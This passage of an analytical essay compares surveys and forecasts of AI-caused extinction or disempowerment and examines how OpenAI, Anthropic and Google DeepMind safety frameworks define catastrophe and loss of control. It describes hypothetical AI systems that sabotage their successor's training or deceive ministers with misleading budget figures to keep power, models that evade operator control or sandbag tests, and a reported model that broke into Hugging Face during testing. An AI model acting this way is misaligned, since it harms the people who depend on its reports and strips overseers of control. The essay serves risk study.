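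| "human inability to control future advanced AI systems", no time limit | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
| "future AI advances", "within the next 100 years" | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |

The AI Impacts survey questions combine extinction and disempowerment into a single probability, and AI Impacts never asked about extinction alone. A researcher would answer 5 percent whether they put extinction at 5 percent and disempowerment at zero, or extinction at 0.1 percent and disempowerment at 4.9 percent.

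AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods (2025) says the organization chose the broader wording because it cared about any scenario that effectively ends humanity, even if some people survive. The *FAQ* acknowledges that nobody can tell how much of the 5 percent refers to literal extinction. Some evidence suggests the share is low, since a number of respondents wrote about other outcomes in their comments, and AI researchers often seem more concerned about problems other than extinction.

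In both 2022 and 2023, the median answer to the question about control was twice the median for extinction or disempowerment from AI by any route. This is puzzling because losing control of AI systems is only one route, so its probability should be no higher than the probability for all routes together. Terrorists, for example, might cause the same outcomes with an obedient system.

Each respondent saw only one version, so none of them contradicted themselves. In 2022, when only about 150 people answered each version, the difference could have been due to chance. In 2023 the means differed by 3.2 points, about 2.7 times the standard error, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Naming a cause may simply make the outcome easier to imagine. But the doubling of the median exaggerates the difference, because people tend to answer in round numbers and a median can jump straight from 5 to 10. The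 share of respondents who gave 10 percent or more rose only from 47 to 51 percent, which was enough to move the median to 10.

Every respondent also got a question about the long-run effects of "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They divided 100 percent among five outcomes, the worst of which was "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The median for that outcome was 5 percent and the mean 9 percent. This mean was little more than half of 16.2 percent, the minimum one would expect given that an "extremely bad" future could include things milder than extinction or disempowerment. Apparently, a question's format can affect the answers as much as the event it describes.

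AI Impacts added the bundled questions in 2022 to check what respondents meant by "extremely bad". In *How bad a future do ML researchers expect?* (2023), Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, noted that the medians were similar and guessed that many respondents were thinking of a disaster on the level of human extinction. That is a fair inference about severity, but it doesn't show whether they expected people to die, because the question she used as a check also covers outcomes in which people survive but are disempowered.

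### Critics of the surveys

The 2023 survey results led to headlines about a 5 percent chance that AI could wipe out humanity. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reported researchers' objections, mostly about who answered the survey and how AI Impacts framed the subject.

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the questions and declined to take part. He thought many of them came from a "doomer" perspective, and he objected that respondents had to assume someone would build high-level machine intelligence. The question with five outcomes requires that assumption, but the three bundled questions do not. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher in Amsterdam, took part and regretted it because the survey encouraged speculation about extinction without specifying a mechanism. A more specific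 question might not have reassured him, since the version that named a cause had the higher median.

Other critics pointed to AI Impacts' funding from organizations linked to effective altruism, or to the choice of venues. Margaret Mitchell of the AI company Hugging Face noted that the survey left out the main conferences on AI ethics. She also suspected that junior people were more likely to reply. Grace and colleagues found that seniority made little difference to how likely respondents thought extremely bad outcomes were.

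AI Impacts answers that its invitation didn't mention risk, and that 95 percent of those who answered any question reached the end of the survey. People who had thought little or very little about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines gave the same 5 percent median as everyone else, a result that campaigners can't have produced.

Some respondents may also have written 5 percent when they meant something far smaller. In one experiment, the organizers of a forecasting tournament gave people examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and asked for answers in the form "1 in X". These people's estimates of extinction were almost a million times lower than those of people asked for a percentage. AI Impacts replies that nobody has replicated this finding, and that a person who wanted a tiny whole number would write 0 or 1, not 5.

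AI Impacts makes a good case that worry about very bad outcomes is common among AI researchers. It describes the figures as rough estimates and doesn't claim that the researchers forecast well. Better sampling would not separate the risk of extinction from the risk of disempowerment.

*Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, from the UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation, reports a survey that asked more than 4,000 AI researchers "What worries you most about AI?" without specifying any outcomes. Existential threats were not their main concern. Both this finding and the risk estimates can be right, because someone who sees a 5 percent chance of extinction or disempowerment may still worry more about disinformation, which is already here.

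### Newer answers to the same question

The results of AI Impacts' 2024 survey were still "coming soon" when the FAQ appeared in October 2025. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) describes a newer survey of AI researchers, which found that more than half favour slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. A researcher could hold this policy preference out of fear for jobs or democracy and still think extinction very unlikely.

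Other groups have answered versions of the bundled question. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that people attending an event at Harvard gave a mean of 50.5 percent beforehand, about three times the researchers' 16.2 percent. The audience had chosen to come, and the organizers had slightly changed the wording and offered ranges instead of asking for an exact number. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports that researchers put the question to 241 language models and got an answer of about 10 percent. This is hardly independent evidence, because language models learn from text that includes human estimates. None of these results shows how much of the probability is for extinction.

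### What 59 leaders meant by "disempowerment"

In February 2026, the organizers of the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for people who work on existential risk and AI safety, asked attendees for the probability of "human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100". Fifty-nine attendees let them publish their answers. The median was 25 percent and the mean was 34 percent. Answers ranged from 5 to 95 percent, and nine people chose 70 percent or more.

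The question doesn't mention AI, so extinction after a nuclear war would count regardless of what started the war. One respondent said most of their probability came from such indirect effects of technology.

The attendees' comments show how much their answers depended on the word "disempowerment".

- One put extinction alone below 10 percent but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, which they thought might not make the future bad.
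- Another didn't count a future as disempowerment if the preferences people would have on reflection still had a major influence, even if humans as they exist today were gone.
- A third counted only futures in which humanity had lost control and few or none of its values survived. Deliberately handing power to a successor species that shared many human values would not count.
- A fourth found the term hard to define because most people today have limited control over how they spend their time.

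Suppose two attendees agree that there is an 8 percent chance of extinction and a 20 percent chance that AI systems will rule over survivors while keeping most human values alive. One counts every permanent loss of power and answers 28 percent, while the other counts only futures without human values and answers 8 percent. Their survey answers would differ by 20 points even though their forecasts are identical.

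In the discussion under the results, one commenter avoided this by answering in two parts. He put the chance of an AI takeover within ten years at about 35 percent and mostly accepted Greenblatt's estimates of how many people it would kill.

Other commenters objected to the sample. One described a circular process in which organizers invite people partly because they share a set of ideas, recommend memos by prominent people who hold those ideas, and then report that leaders agree. He guessed that the group represented about 30 percent of thinking on existential risk and AI safety. An organizer replied that many attendees probably answered before reading the memos, and that their views varied widely. Another commenter pointed out that people who think advanced AI is distant are less likely to become AI safety leaders. The circularity matters most for the survey's questions about spending priorities,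 but people who have made existential risk their career will also tend to give high probabilities. The 25 percent figure is useful as a record of what this group believes, but not as the view of AI experts in general.

### Forecasts of extinction alone

Forecasting tournaments need events that a judge could recognize, and deaths are easier to count than lost influence. In *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, the Forecasting Research Institute announced the results of its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. The 169 participants were 89 experts and 80 "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions over short periods. They worked first alone and then in groups, and tried to persuade one another.

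The tournament collected separate forecasts for catastrophe, defined as the death of more than 10 percent of humanity within five years, and extinction, defined as fewer than 5,000 people left alive. According to a post on the EA Forum, superforecasters put the chance of an AI-caused catastrophe by 2100 at 2.13 percent and experts at 12 percent. For AI-caused extinction by 2100, Grace and colleagues give medians of 0.38 percent for superforecasters, 3 percent for AI experts and 4.75 percent for specialists in existential risk generally. Both superforecasters and experts therefore considered extinction several times less likely than catastrophe.

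Neither event includes disempowerment without mass death. A forecaster certain that AI systems would take over but let everyone live should have answered zero to both questions.

Forecasts of "existential catastrophe" can cover different outcomes. AI Impacts' *AI Risk Surveys* (2023) quotes an early report on the tournament in The Economist, which used the term for an outcome with fewer than 5,000 survivors. The same page lists a survey of safety researchers about whether the future's overall value would be "drastically less than it could have been". That description could include a comfortable life under AI rule, or even a good future that might have been far better.

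The Forecasting Research Institute ran into the same difficulty when it brought together people concerned about AI and people who were sceptical. It first wanted to define existential catastrophe roughly as Ord does, but couldn't find a satisfactory way to judge whether a dystopia was unrecoverable. It settled on extinction or a collapse that kept the world economy below $1 trillion a year, or the population below a million, for a million years. A commenter pointed out that a permanent totalitarian regime probably wouldn't shrink the economy or the population that far. The definition therefore leaves out most of what people mean by disempowerment.

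*Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports that the sceptical and concerned groups were about 20 percentage points apart on existential catastrophe by 2100, and that debate barely changed their estimates. They were much closer on whether AI would cause a major fall in population, very low self-reported well-being or extinction within a thousand years, with medians of 30 percent for the sceptics and 40 percent for the concerned group. Part of their disagreement may therefore be about timing or about what counts as a catastrophe. Since this broader question changed both the event and the period, we can't tell which change brought the estimates closer.

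The institute now surveys a standing panel of experts, superforecasters and members of the public. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports the panel's answers from May and June 2026. The main AI question is again about the deaths of more than 10 percent of humanity within five years. The median expert gives a 2 percent chance that this happens because of AI by 2100 if AI progress is slow, and a 10 percent chance if AI matches or surpasses the best people at most things by 2030.

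The same panel gave far higher numbers for a smaller disaster. The median expert saw a 62 percent chance that by 2050 AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage. The median estimate for the death of a tenth of humanity by 2050 was 1 percent with slow progress and 5 percent with rapid progress. The panel also forecast how many of the world's ten largest economies would be authoritarian by 2040. That question is about power, but it concerns human rulers, who can be removed.

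*The Economics of p(doom)* reports that in March 2026, users of the forecasting platform Metaculus put the chance of extinction or near-extinction by 2100 at 5 percent, with AI accounting for about 3 percentage points of that. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 272 experts judged 18 of 24 AI risks to have more than a 10 percent chance of a "catastrophic" outcome between 2025 and 2030. In that study, an outcome with no deaths could count as catastrophic if it caused $100 billion in financial losses.

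### The public warnings of 2026

In September 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and warned on X that people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* included his statement and replies from two colleagues. Over the following weeks, readers saw at least four kinds of warning.

- Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote that AI "could kill all humans", and put the chance above 10 percent within the next decade.
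- Samuel Marks, who leads Anthropic's work on overseeing AI systems more capable than their supervisors, wrote of "human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)". He thought it could happen in the next few years but gave no probability.
- Christiano saw a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". In November, at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto, he spoke of a high risk of an AI takeover within three years.
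- Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had told Axios in 2025 that there was a 25 percent chance of things going "really, really badly".

Only Hubinger specified an event, a period and a probability. Amodei's 25 percent is especially hard to interpret. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) quotes an earlier estimate of his, a 10 to 25 percent chance of something going catastrophically wrong "on the scale of human civilization". That description would include extinction, but it might also include a collapse from which people recovered within a century.

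Some news reports treated all of this as one prediction. In an article on the panic, Axios wrote that others had echoed Hubinger's position for years, and cited Amodei's 25 percent beside Geoffrey Hinton's 10 to 20 percent for extinction. Semafor reported Christiano's fear of losing control under the headline *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* explained that "doom" means extinction to some people and collapse or loss of control to others, but then listed everyone's probability of doom together without identifying which meaning each person had in mind.

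Researchers and critics make the same mistake of reporting a broader outcome as extinction, which makes people seem surer of extinction than they are. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) reports AI Impacts' 14.4 percent mean as "extinction risk". It also lists Christiano's 46 percent, which covered any irreversible mess, next to Yudkowsky's figure of more than 95 percent, though it warns that definitions of doom vary. *The Economics of p(doom)* attributes to Ord a one-in-six chance of human extinction by 2100, but his figure was for existential catastrophe, including unrecoverable dystopias, over the next hundred years.

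Some researchers put the chance of extinction itself at about 10 percent. Hinton told the BBC that 10 percent seemed "a not unreasonable estimate", and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind said there was at least a 10 percent chance, according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. Hubinger was also warning about extinction itself, not speaking loosely about disempowerment.

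Amanda Shendruk rejects such numbers. In *Stop trusting the extinction math* (2026), she calls them hunches with a percent sign, because nobody has data on AI-caused extinction. She is right that they aren't measurements. AI Impacts argues that any policy on AI rests on guesses about the future, so it is better to state them. But a stated guess helps only if readers know which outcome it refers to. Shendruk's article defines p(doom) as the probability of extinction and applies that definition to everyone's estimates, including Amodei's. It also changes Hubinger's "within the next decade" to "by 2030".

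### Similarly bad to what?

Sebastian Benthall objects to Marks's phrase "similarly bad outcomes". In *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)* (2026), he asks what could be similarly bad to human extinction. He treats risk as a product of a hazard, whatever is exposed to it, and how vulnerable that is. In a forecast of extinction, every human life is exposed. If AI systems might dominate humanity instead, he writes, "It's a different Exposure", and researchers need different evidence. They would ask epidemiologists whether a virus could kill everyone, but to judge whether AI systems could dominate people, they would study how past rulers used technology and whether people could sabotage the supply of chips and electricity.

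People who warn of disempowerment can answer his question about badness with Greaves's test, which lasting misery under AI rule could meet. But this makes "similarly bad" a value judgement, which each speaker makes differently and seldom explains. AI Impacts' phrase "similarly permanent and severe" has the same problem. A respondent who thinks comfortable survival under AI rule is far less severe than extinction can leave it out of their risk estimate, however likely they consider it.

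Benthall's point about evidence holds even if the outcomes are equally bad. A new vaccine might lower the risk of extinction without affecting the risk of disempowerment, and an answer that covers both would not show that only one risk had changed.

### Comparing the figures

Some one-way comparisons are still possible. If a person's beliefs are consistent, then

P(extinction within ten years) ≤ P(extinction by 2100) ≤ P(extinction or disempowerment by 2100) ≤ P(extinction or disempowerment at any time)

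Hubinger puts extinction above 10 percent, so he must put every broader outcome above 10 percent too. He is therefore more worried than the median respondent to AI Impacts' general question, who put the broadest outcome at 5 percent. We can't infer that respondent's estimate for extinction from the 5 percent figure. It can't consistently be higher than 5 percent, but it might be 3 percent, like that of the tournament's AI experts, or 0.01 percent.

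In the table, "roughly" marks comparisons in which the event or the conditions differ somewhat. The respondents also differ from row to row, so even in a fair comparison, the difference between estimates may reflect who answered more than the risk from AI.

| Source | Event | Period | Figure | Comparable with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, general question | Extinction or similarly severe disempowerment because of AI | No limit | Median 5% | The language models' 10%; roughly, the Harvard audience |
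| AI Impacts, question about control | The same, because people can't control AI | No limit | Median 10% | The same question in 2022 |
| AI Impacts, 100-year question | Extinction or similarly severe disempowerment because of AI | 100 years | Median 5% | Roughly, the summit leaders |
| Summit leaders, 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment from any cause | Before 2100 | Median 25% | Roughly, AI Impacts' 100-year question |
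| Forecasting Research Institute, 2022 tournament | Fewer than 5,000 people alive because of AI | By 2100 | 0.38% (superforecasters), 3% (AI experts) | Roughly, Metaculus |
| Metaculus, 2026 | Extinction or near-extinction because of AI | By 2100 | About 3% | Roughly, the tournament's extinction figures |
| Forecasting Research Institute, 2022 tournament | Over 10% of people die within five years because of AI | By 2100 | 2.13% (superforecasters), 12% (experts) | Roughly, the 2026 panel |
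| Forecasting Research Institute, 2026 panel | Over 10% of people die within five years because of AI | By 2100 | 2% (slow progress), 10% (rapid progress) | Roughly, the tournament's catastrophe figures |
| *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* | For example, over 1 million deaths or $100 billion lost | 2025–2030 | Over 10% for 18 of 24 risks | None of the others |
| Hubinger | AI kills all humans | Ten years | Over 10% | The tournament's extinction figures, as a minimum for 2100 |
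| Marks | Extinction or "similarly bad outcomes" | Next few years | None | None of the others |
| Christiano, November 2026 | AI takeover | Three years | "High risk" | None of the others |
| Amodei | Things go "really, really badly" | Not stated | 25% | None of the others |

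## What AI companies' safety frameworks count as catastrophe

Leading AI developers have built their safety frameworks around capability thresholds instead of probabilities of catastrophe, because a company deciding whether to release a model needs to know whether that model calls for stronger safeguards. A survey's estimate of a 5 percent chance of extinction or disempowerment is little help with that decision. The outcomes a framework covers depend on which abilities the company monitors and how much harm it had in mind when it chose them.

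### Why companies test for abilities

A company can test whether a model would help a beginner make a known biological weapon, but nobody can test whether a model would cause human extinction. The company can run the weapons test before release, while it still controls who uses the model. Knowing which dangerous ability a model has also helps the company choose a safeguard. If the danger is misuse, the company can train the model to refuse harmful requests and can monitor for users who get around the refusals. If the danger is theft, it can tighten security around the model's weights, the numbers that make up the model.

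OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), for example, sets out detailed rules that people can agree to even if they disagree about the probability of doom. Before a release, OpenAI runs automated tests. If a model reaches scores set in advance, it may have reached a threshold, and an internal Safety Advisory Group decides whether it has or asks for a closer study. A model at the lower threshold, "High", needs adequate safeguards before release, and a model at the upper threshold, "Critical", needs them during development too.

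In August 2026, OpenAI paused work on a model called Astra because it might have reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity, although no one had used it to cause a catastrophe. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, confirmed that Astra had reached the threshold. With the right tools, it could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them, without a person guiding each step.

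Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, describes the monitoring OpenAI introduced that summer. It checks all the text a model produces, aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes, and adds about 20 percent to computing costs. But OpenAI wasn't running it on another unreleased model, which broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a test. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, said the company had underestimated what that model could do. Safeguards tied to a threshold only help if the company realizes that a model might be near it.

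OpenAI announced in August that it was rewriting the framework, but its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published in November, still uses the three categories of dangerous ability from 2025: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement.

In February, Anthropic (2026) decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but said that ruling this out was getting harder and took more subjective judgement than it would like. It therefore also published a report on the risk that the model might sabotage its work.

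### How much harm counts

OpenAI's 2025 thresholds are meant to prevent "severe harm", which it defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. All greater harms fall into the same class, and the worst biological case OpenAI describes is millions of deaths. In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the threshold for new chemical and biological weapons starts at consequences comparable to those of COVID-19. Neither company sets a separate threshold for a weapon that could kill everyone.

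This is reasonable if the safeguards would be the same. A model that refuses to help with a weapon that could kill a million people should also refuse to help with one that could kill eight billion. But someone who considers extinction far worse than any other disaster, as Krueger does, would presumably want a wider safety margin against it.

OpenAI wrote a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to comply with American and European rules. It sets a much lower threshold for severe harm, such as more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident, figures that come from the law. OpenAI acknowledges that its two frameworks may define catastrophic risk differently. The lower threshold covers many more accidents but hardly affects whether disempowerment counts, because disempowerment need not kill anyone.

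Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy, in force since 8 July 2026, uses "catastrophic risk" to mean the worst harms that advanced AI could do, such as existential threats or the "fundamental destabilization of global systems". It sets no numerical threshold for these harms. Anthropic uses the term in its plain meaning and deals with legal definitions in separate documents.

Under this definition, a catastrophe doesn't require any deaths. Permanent disempowerment would be an existential threat in Ord's sense if it destroyed enough of humanity's potential, and a sudden AI takeover would destabilize global systems even if everyone lived. The definition fits gradual disempowerment less well, because global systems might run smoothly without human influence. It also leaves so much to judgement that two Anthropic employees could both apply the policy and still disagree about whether a comfortable life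 under AI rule is an existential threat.

Google DeepMind sets thresholds, called critical capability levels, at which a model without safeguards may pose a "heightened risk of severe harm". Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) announced the third version of the company's framework in *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework*. In April 2026, Google DeepMind added lower levels in certain domains to spot less extreme risks sooner.

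### OpenAI's five criteria

OpenAI explains more fully than the others why some dangers get a threshold. An ability can become a "Tracked Category" only if the risk it creates meets five criteria. The table applies them to a pandemic that someone starts with AI help and to gradual disempowerment. The verdicts in the last two columns are not OpenAI's.

| Criterion | What OpenAI requires | Pandemic started with AI help | Gradual disempowerment |
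|---|---|---|---|
| Plausible | A causal path from the ability to severe harm | Yes | Arguably |
| Measurable | Tests that closely track the potential for harm | Roughly | No agreed test |
| Severe | Thousands dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars lost | Yes | Not if nobody dies and the economy grows |
| Net new | Not possible at that scale or cost with the tools of about 2021 | Yes, if AI removes the need for rare expertise | Yes |
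| Instantaneous or irremediable | People feel the harm at once, or nobody can feasibly undo it | Yes | Only if people can't regain their influence |

Gradual disempowerment can meet the last criterion if it is permanent, because a slow harm can qualify when there is no feasible way to undo it. The obstacles are severity and measurability. OpenAI could remove the severity obstacle by changing its definition of severe harm, for instance to include the permanent loss of elected control over a government. Making disempowerment measurable needs research that nobody has finished.

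OpenAI removed persuasion from its framework's tracked risks in 2025 because it didn't fit the definition of severe harm. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* describes the revision as "a sharper focus on the specific risks that matter most". The company argued that many problems with AI persuasion need solutions across society. It still prohibits using its products for political campaigning and investigates attempts to use them in influence operations.

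Google DeepMind did the opposite in the same year, adding a threshold for models that people could misuse to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviors" in high-stakes situations. According to Flynn and colleagues, the change must also be likely to cause additional harm on a severe scale. If a model persuaded voters to hand over their power but left them otherwise well off, the threshold would apply only if the company counted the loss of power itself as severe harm.

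Manipulation has since returned to OpenAI's rules through the Frontier Governance Framework, which covers campaigns to sway public opinion or undermine democratic processes. OpenAI calls its approach exploratory and thinks monitoring after release may work better than testing before it. That is probably right, since whether a model can swing an election depends on who uses it and how many people they reach. But relying on monitoring sacrifices the main advantage of thresholds, that a company can act before release.

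### Thresholds for losing control of a model

OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework uses "loss of control" narrowly, to mean losing control of a model. This includes cases in which a model evades its developer's or user's controls, or does something on its own that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it. The list of crimes includes nothing like a coup, so an AI system that took over a government without committing any of them would count only because it had evaded its developer's or user's controls.

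OpenAI sorts models into three tiers by how autonomous they are, how well they can deceive people, and how likely they are to be capable of unsanctioned action. It calls these tiers exploratory, except where they concern AI self-improvement. The tiers don't measure how much of society depends on a model.

Anthropic's threshold for "misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings" includes dependence among its criteria. It applies to AI systems that people rely on heavily, that have extensive access to sensitive assets, and that have at least a moderate capacity to pursue goals on their own and hide what they are doing. Anthropic considers the threshold met when such systems could plausibly carry out sabotage that led to "irreversibly and substantially higher odds of a later global catastrophe".

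Suppose AI systems at an AI company secretly alter the training of their successor. Nobody is hurt, and the new model behaves well for years. But the chance of a global catastrophe has risen from 5 to 15 percent, and nobody can lower it again because nobody knows about the sabotage. A harm threshold based on deaths wouldn't be met until the catastrophe happened. Under Anthropic's wording, the sabotage is the decisive event. Carlsmith worries about loss of control for a similar reason, which is that people may lose the ability to correct their mistakes long before they suffer for them.

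An AI system meets the threshold if it plausibly could do this at someone's direction, or because training accidentally gave it such a goal. It doesn't have to show any sign of having that goal. The same model might therefore meet the threshold in a defence ministry but not in a call centre. Anthropic expects the risk to arise first inside AI companies, and later perhaps in governments.

Google DeepMind also considers that misaligned models might stop their operators from directing, modifying or shutting them down. Flynn and colleagues explain that the company's earlier framework used warning levels for deceptive reasoning. The third version adds procedures for models that can greatly speed up AI research. When a model reaches a relevant threshold, the company reviews a safety case, a detailed argument that the company has reduced the risk to a manageable level. For the most advanced research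 models, it does this before large-scale internal use as well as before release.

Anthropic and OpenAI have both given less weight to a model's ability to survive and copy itself without human help, one of the abilities most directly connected with losing control of AI. Anthropic's first policy, in 2023, had a threshold for this ability. In 2024, the company turned the threshold into a checkpoint that prompted further evaluation, because it no longer thought the original level of the ability called for stronger safeguards. The ability isn't among the four thresholds in version 3.4 of the policy. In 2025, OpenAI moved the same ability to a list of "Research Categories", along with sabotaging safeguards and deliberately underperforming on tests, because it had not yet worked out well enough how these abilities would cause severe harm. Both companies have kept a full threshold for the ability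 to help make weapons.

### Automated research and the balance of power

Another of Anthropic's thresholds covers AI that could automate or dramatically speed up the work of large, top-tier research teams in fields such as weapons, energy, robotics and AI. Anthropic chose fields in which fast progress could threaten international security or cause "rapid disruptions to the global balance of power".

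For now, Anthropic tests only for automated AI research. It would consider the threshold met in either of two cases:

- Its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost.
- AI progress doubles in speed, and automated research is plausibly a large part of the reason.

Doubling the rate of progress squares the yearly gain. If better algorithms and more computing power together normally make AI training nine times as effective in a year, two years' progress in one year would make it 9 × 9 = 81 times as effective. Progress must also be twice as fast as the best sustained rate Anthropic saw before AI made a significant contribution to the research.

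The July revision narrowed the second test. Suppose a shortage of chips would have halved the rate of progress, but AI systems doing research double it again, so the overall rate stays the same. Anthropic would not consider the threshold crossed, because the trend might continue. That makes sense if the fear is runaway acceleration, but it is less reassuring to someone worried about human control, because AI systems would already be doing much of the work of designing their successors. The first test would still apply once they could do all of that work.

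OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires a larger speed-up. Its Critical threshold for self-improvement is either a superhuman AI researcher or a sustained period in which AI models improve five times as fast as in 2024. OpenAI's reason is that risks could then emerge faster than people could find and deal with them, including risks to human control of the AI system itself.

A rapid disruption to the balance of power could also mean a takeover by humans. Anthropic recommends that once a model reaches the automated research threshold, developers show that even insiders with full access, including the chief executive, could not use it to cause catastrophic harm. This covers a chief executive seizing power without violence only if "catastrophic harm" includes a bloodless dictatorship.

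### What a company has to do at a threshold

A company may continue development after reaching a threshold. Anthropic separates its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, and says it can't commit to following the recommendations if other companies don't. It argues that if one developer paused and the others didn't, the companies with the weakest protections would set the pace. It does commit to delaying development as needed in two cases. If it has a clear lead with a model that can automate AI research, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It will also delay if all its leading competitors can make such an argument and it has not yet matched their safeguards.

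OpenAI may lower its requirements if a competitor releases an equally dangerous model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI has to announce the change, keep its safeguards stronger than the competitor's, and judge that the change won't meaningfully raise the overall risk of severe harm.

Anthropic also publishes Risk Reports every three to six months that explain whether the benefits of its models justify the risks. This comparison is difficult for disempowerment because automating a government can quickly shorten queues and lower costs, while people's loss of influence over it may go unrecorded.

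### A country that runs on AI

In a hypothetical country, the government buys AI systems from a single developer. At first the systems answer letters and check tax returns. Six years later they award contracts, assign police patrols and draft nearly every law. Nobody has died or reported an incident, and public services are better than ever. Ministers still sign every decision, but when a newly elected government tries to change the budget, it finds that no human official knows how to write one.

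First suppose that the AI systems have only done what officials asked. The Preparedness Framework has no threshold for this, since none of its three categories concerns running a government and there is no severe harm in OpenAI's sense. If the model had crossed the cybersecurity threshold for unrelated reasons, OpenAI would add safeguards against hacking, and the ministries could go on using the model.

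Under the Frontier Governance Framework, whether ministers have lost control depends on what it means to be able to shut a model down. They could switch the AI systems off, but pensions would go unpaid the next day. They have lost control only if they must be able to shut the systems down without ruining the country, rather than just have the technical ability to do it. The framework's definition concerns control of a model, so the technical reading seems more natural. The model may well be in one of the higher tiers anyway, but that would be because of its capabilities, whether or not a government had bought it.

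Google DeepMind's provisions on misalignment don't seem to apply either, because the AI systems aren't resisting their operators. Its manipulation threshold could apply if officials used the model to win over voters, but in this example they don't need to.

The government in this case could well meet Anthropic's threshold for high-stakes settings, because it relies heavily on AI systems with access to nearly everything. The threshold also requires that sabotage by these systems could plausibly raise the odds of a global catastrophe, which is more likely to be true in a nuclear power than in a small country without an army. Anthropic recommends that the developer make a strong argument that the systems won't carry out such sabotage. That argument would be correct here, but it wouldn't stop the government from losing its ability to manage without them.

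Now suppose that the AI systems protect their position by giving ministers misleading figures that make any proposal to take work back look unaffordable. They have then taken over one country's administration, still without an incident or a death. This now fits OpenAI's definition of loss of control, and probably Google DeepMind's concern about models that interfere with their operators. Anthropic's threshold is also easier to meet, because AI systems that deceive ministers about the budget could deceive them about more dangerous things. The Preparedness Framework still has no tracked category for this, although OpenAI lists the underlying abilities among those it is researching.

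| Framework | The AI systems obey | The AI systems secretly protect their position |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy | Probably met, but the remedy addresses sabotage | Met, if they could raise the odds of a global catastrophe |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | Not met | Not met, unless the model crosses a threshold for another reason |
| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework | Not as a loss of control, on the natural reading | Fits the definition of loss of control |
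| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework | Apparently not met | Probably within its concern about misalignment |

One country is only part of humanity, and its citizens might still get help from abroad. But companies apply their thresholds to one model or group of models at a time, so if the first government's dependence doesn't trigger a threshold, the hundredth's probably won't either.

A company could reply that this isn't its responsibility. A government decides how many officials to keep, and a developer can't find out before release what a ministry will do with its product in six years. That is a good reason not to require a test before release, but a weaker reason not to look afterwards, because companies can see a good deal of how people use their models. Sharma and colleagues found patterns of dependence in users' conversations with Claude, and a developer could also ask its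 largest government customers whether they could still do the work without AI.

### Limiting how far AI can exceed people

In November 2026, OpenAI proposed limiting how much smarter than people a superintelligence may be, and gave keeping humanity in control of its own future as a reason. Chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman signed the proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*. Under it, developers would agree on the limits and would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each new threshold.

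Altman and Brockman argue that people might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned AI system, because "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control". They also said they would rather never build superintelligence than give up humanity's control over its future (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*). This concern is broader than AI takeover, in which AI systems act against their developers' intentions. It also differs greatly from a threshold of thousands of deaths, since on this view a future in which everyone lived well under AI rule could still be a failure.

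The limits could loosen as safety techniques improve and as people become more capable. In *People must remain in control of the future*, a short commentary with the same title as OpenAI's post, Downes (2026) calls the proposal a fancy way of saying "there are no limits". He would be right if each company decided for itself when to loosen the limits. If a company had to convince someone else first, the limits could still hold it back for years.

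Pachocki has suggested a yardstick called perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. For a text of N pieces, where p₁ is the probability the model gave to the first piece before seeing it, p₂ the probability it gave to the second, and so on,

perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(−1/N)

If a model gives the first piece a probability of 1/2 and the second 1/8, the product is 1/16 and the perplexity is 4. A better model gives higher probabilities to what comes next, so its perplexity is lower. Researchers often use the logarithm of perplexity, called the loss. A limit would therefore set an agreed minimum loss, and a company could not train models below it until it had reached some milestone in its ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour.

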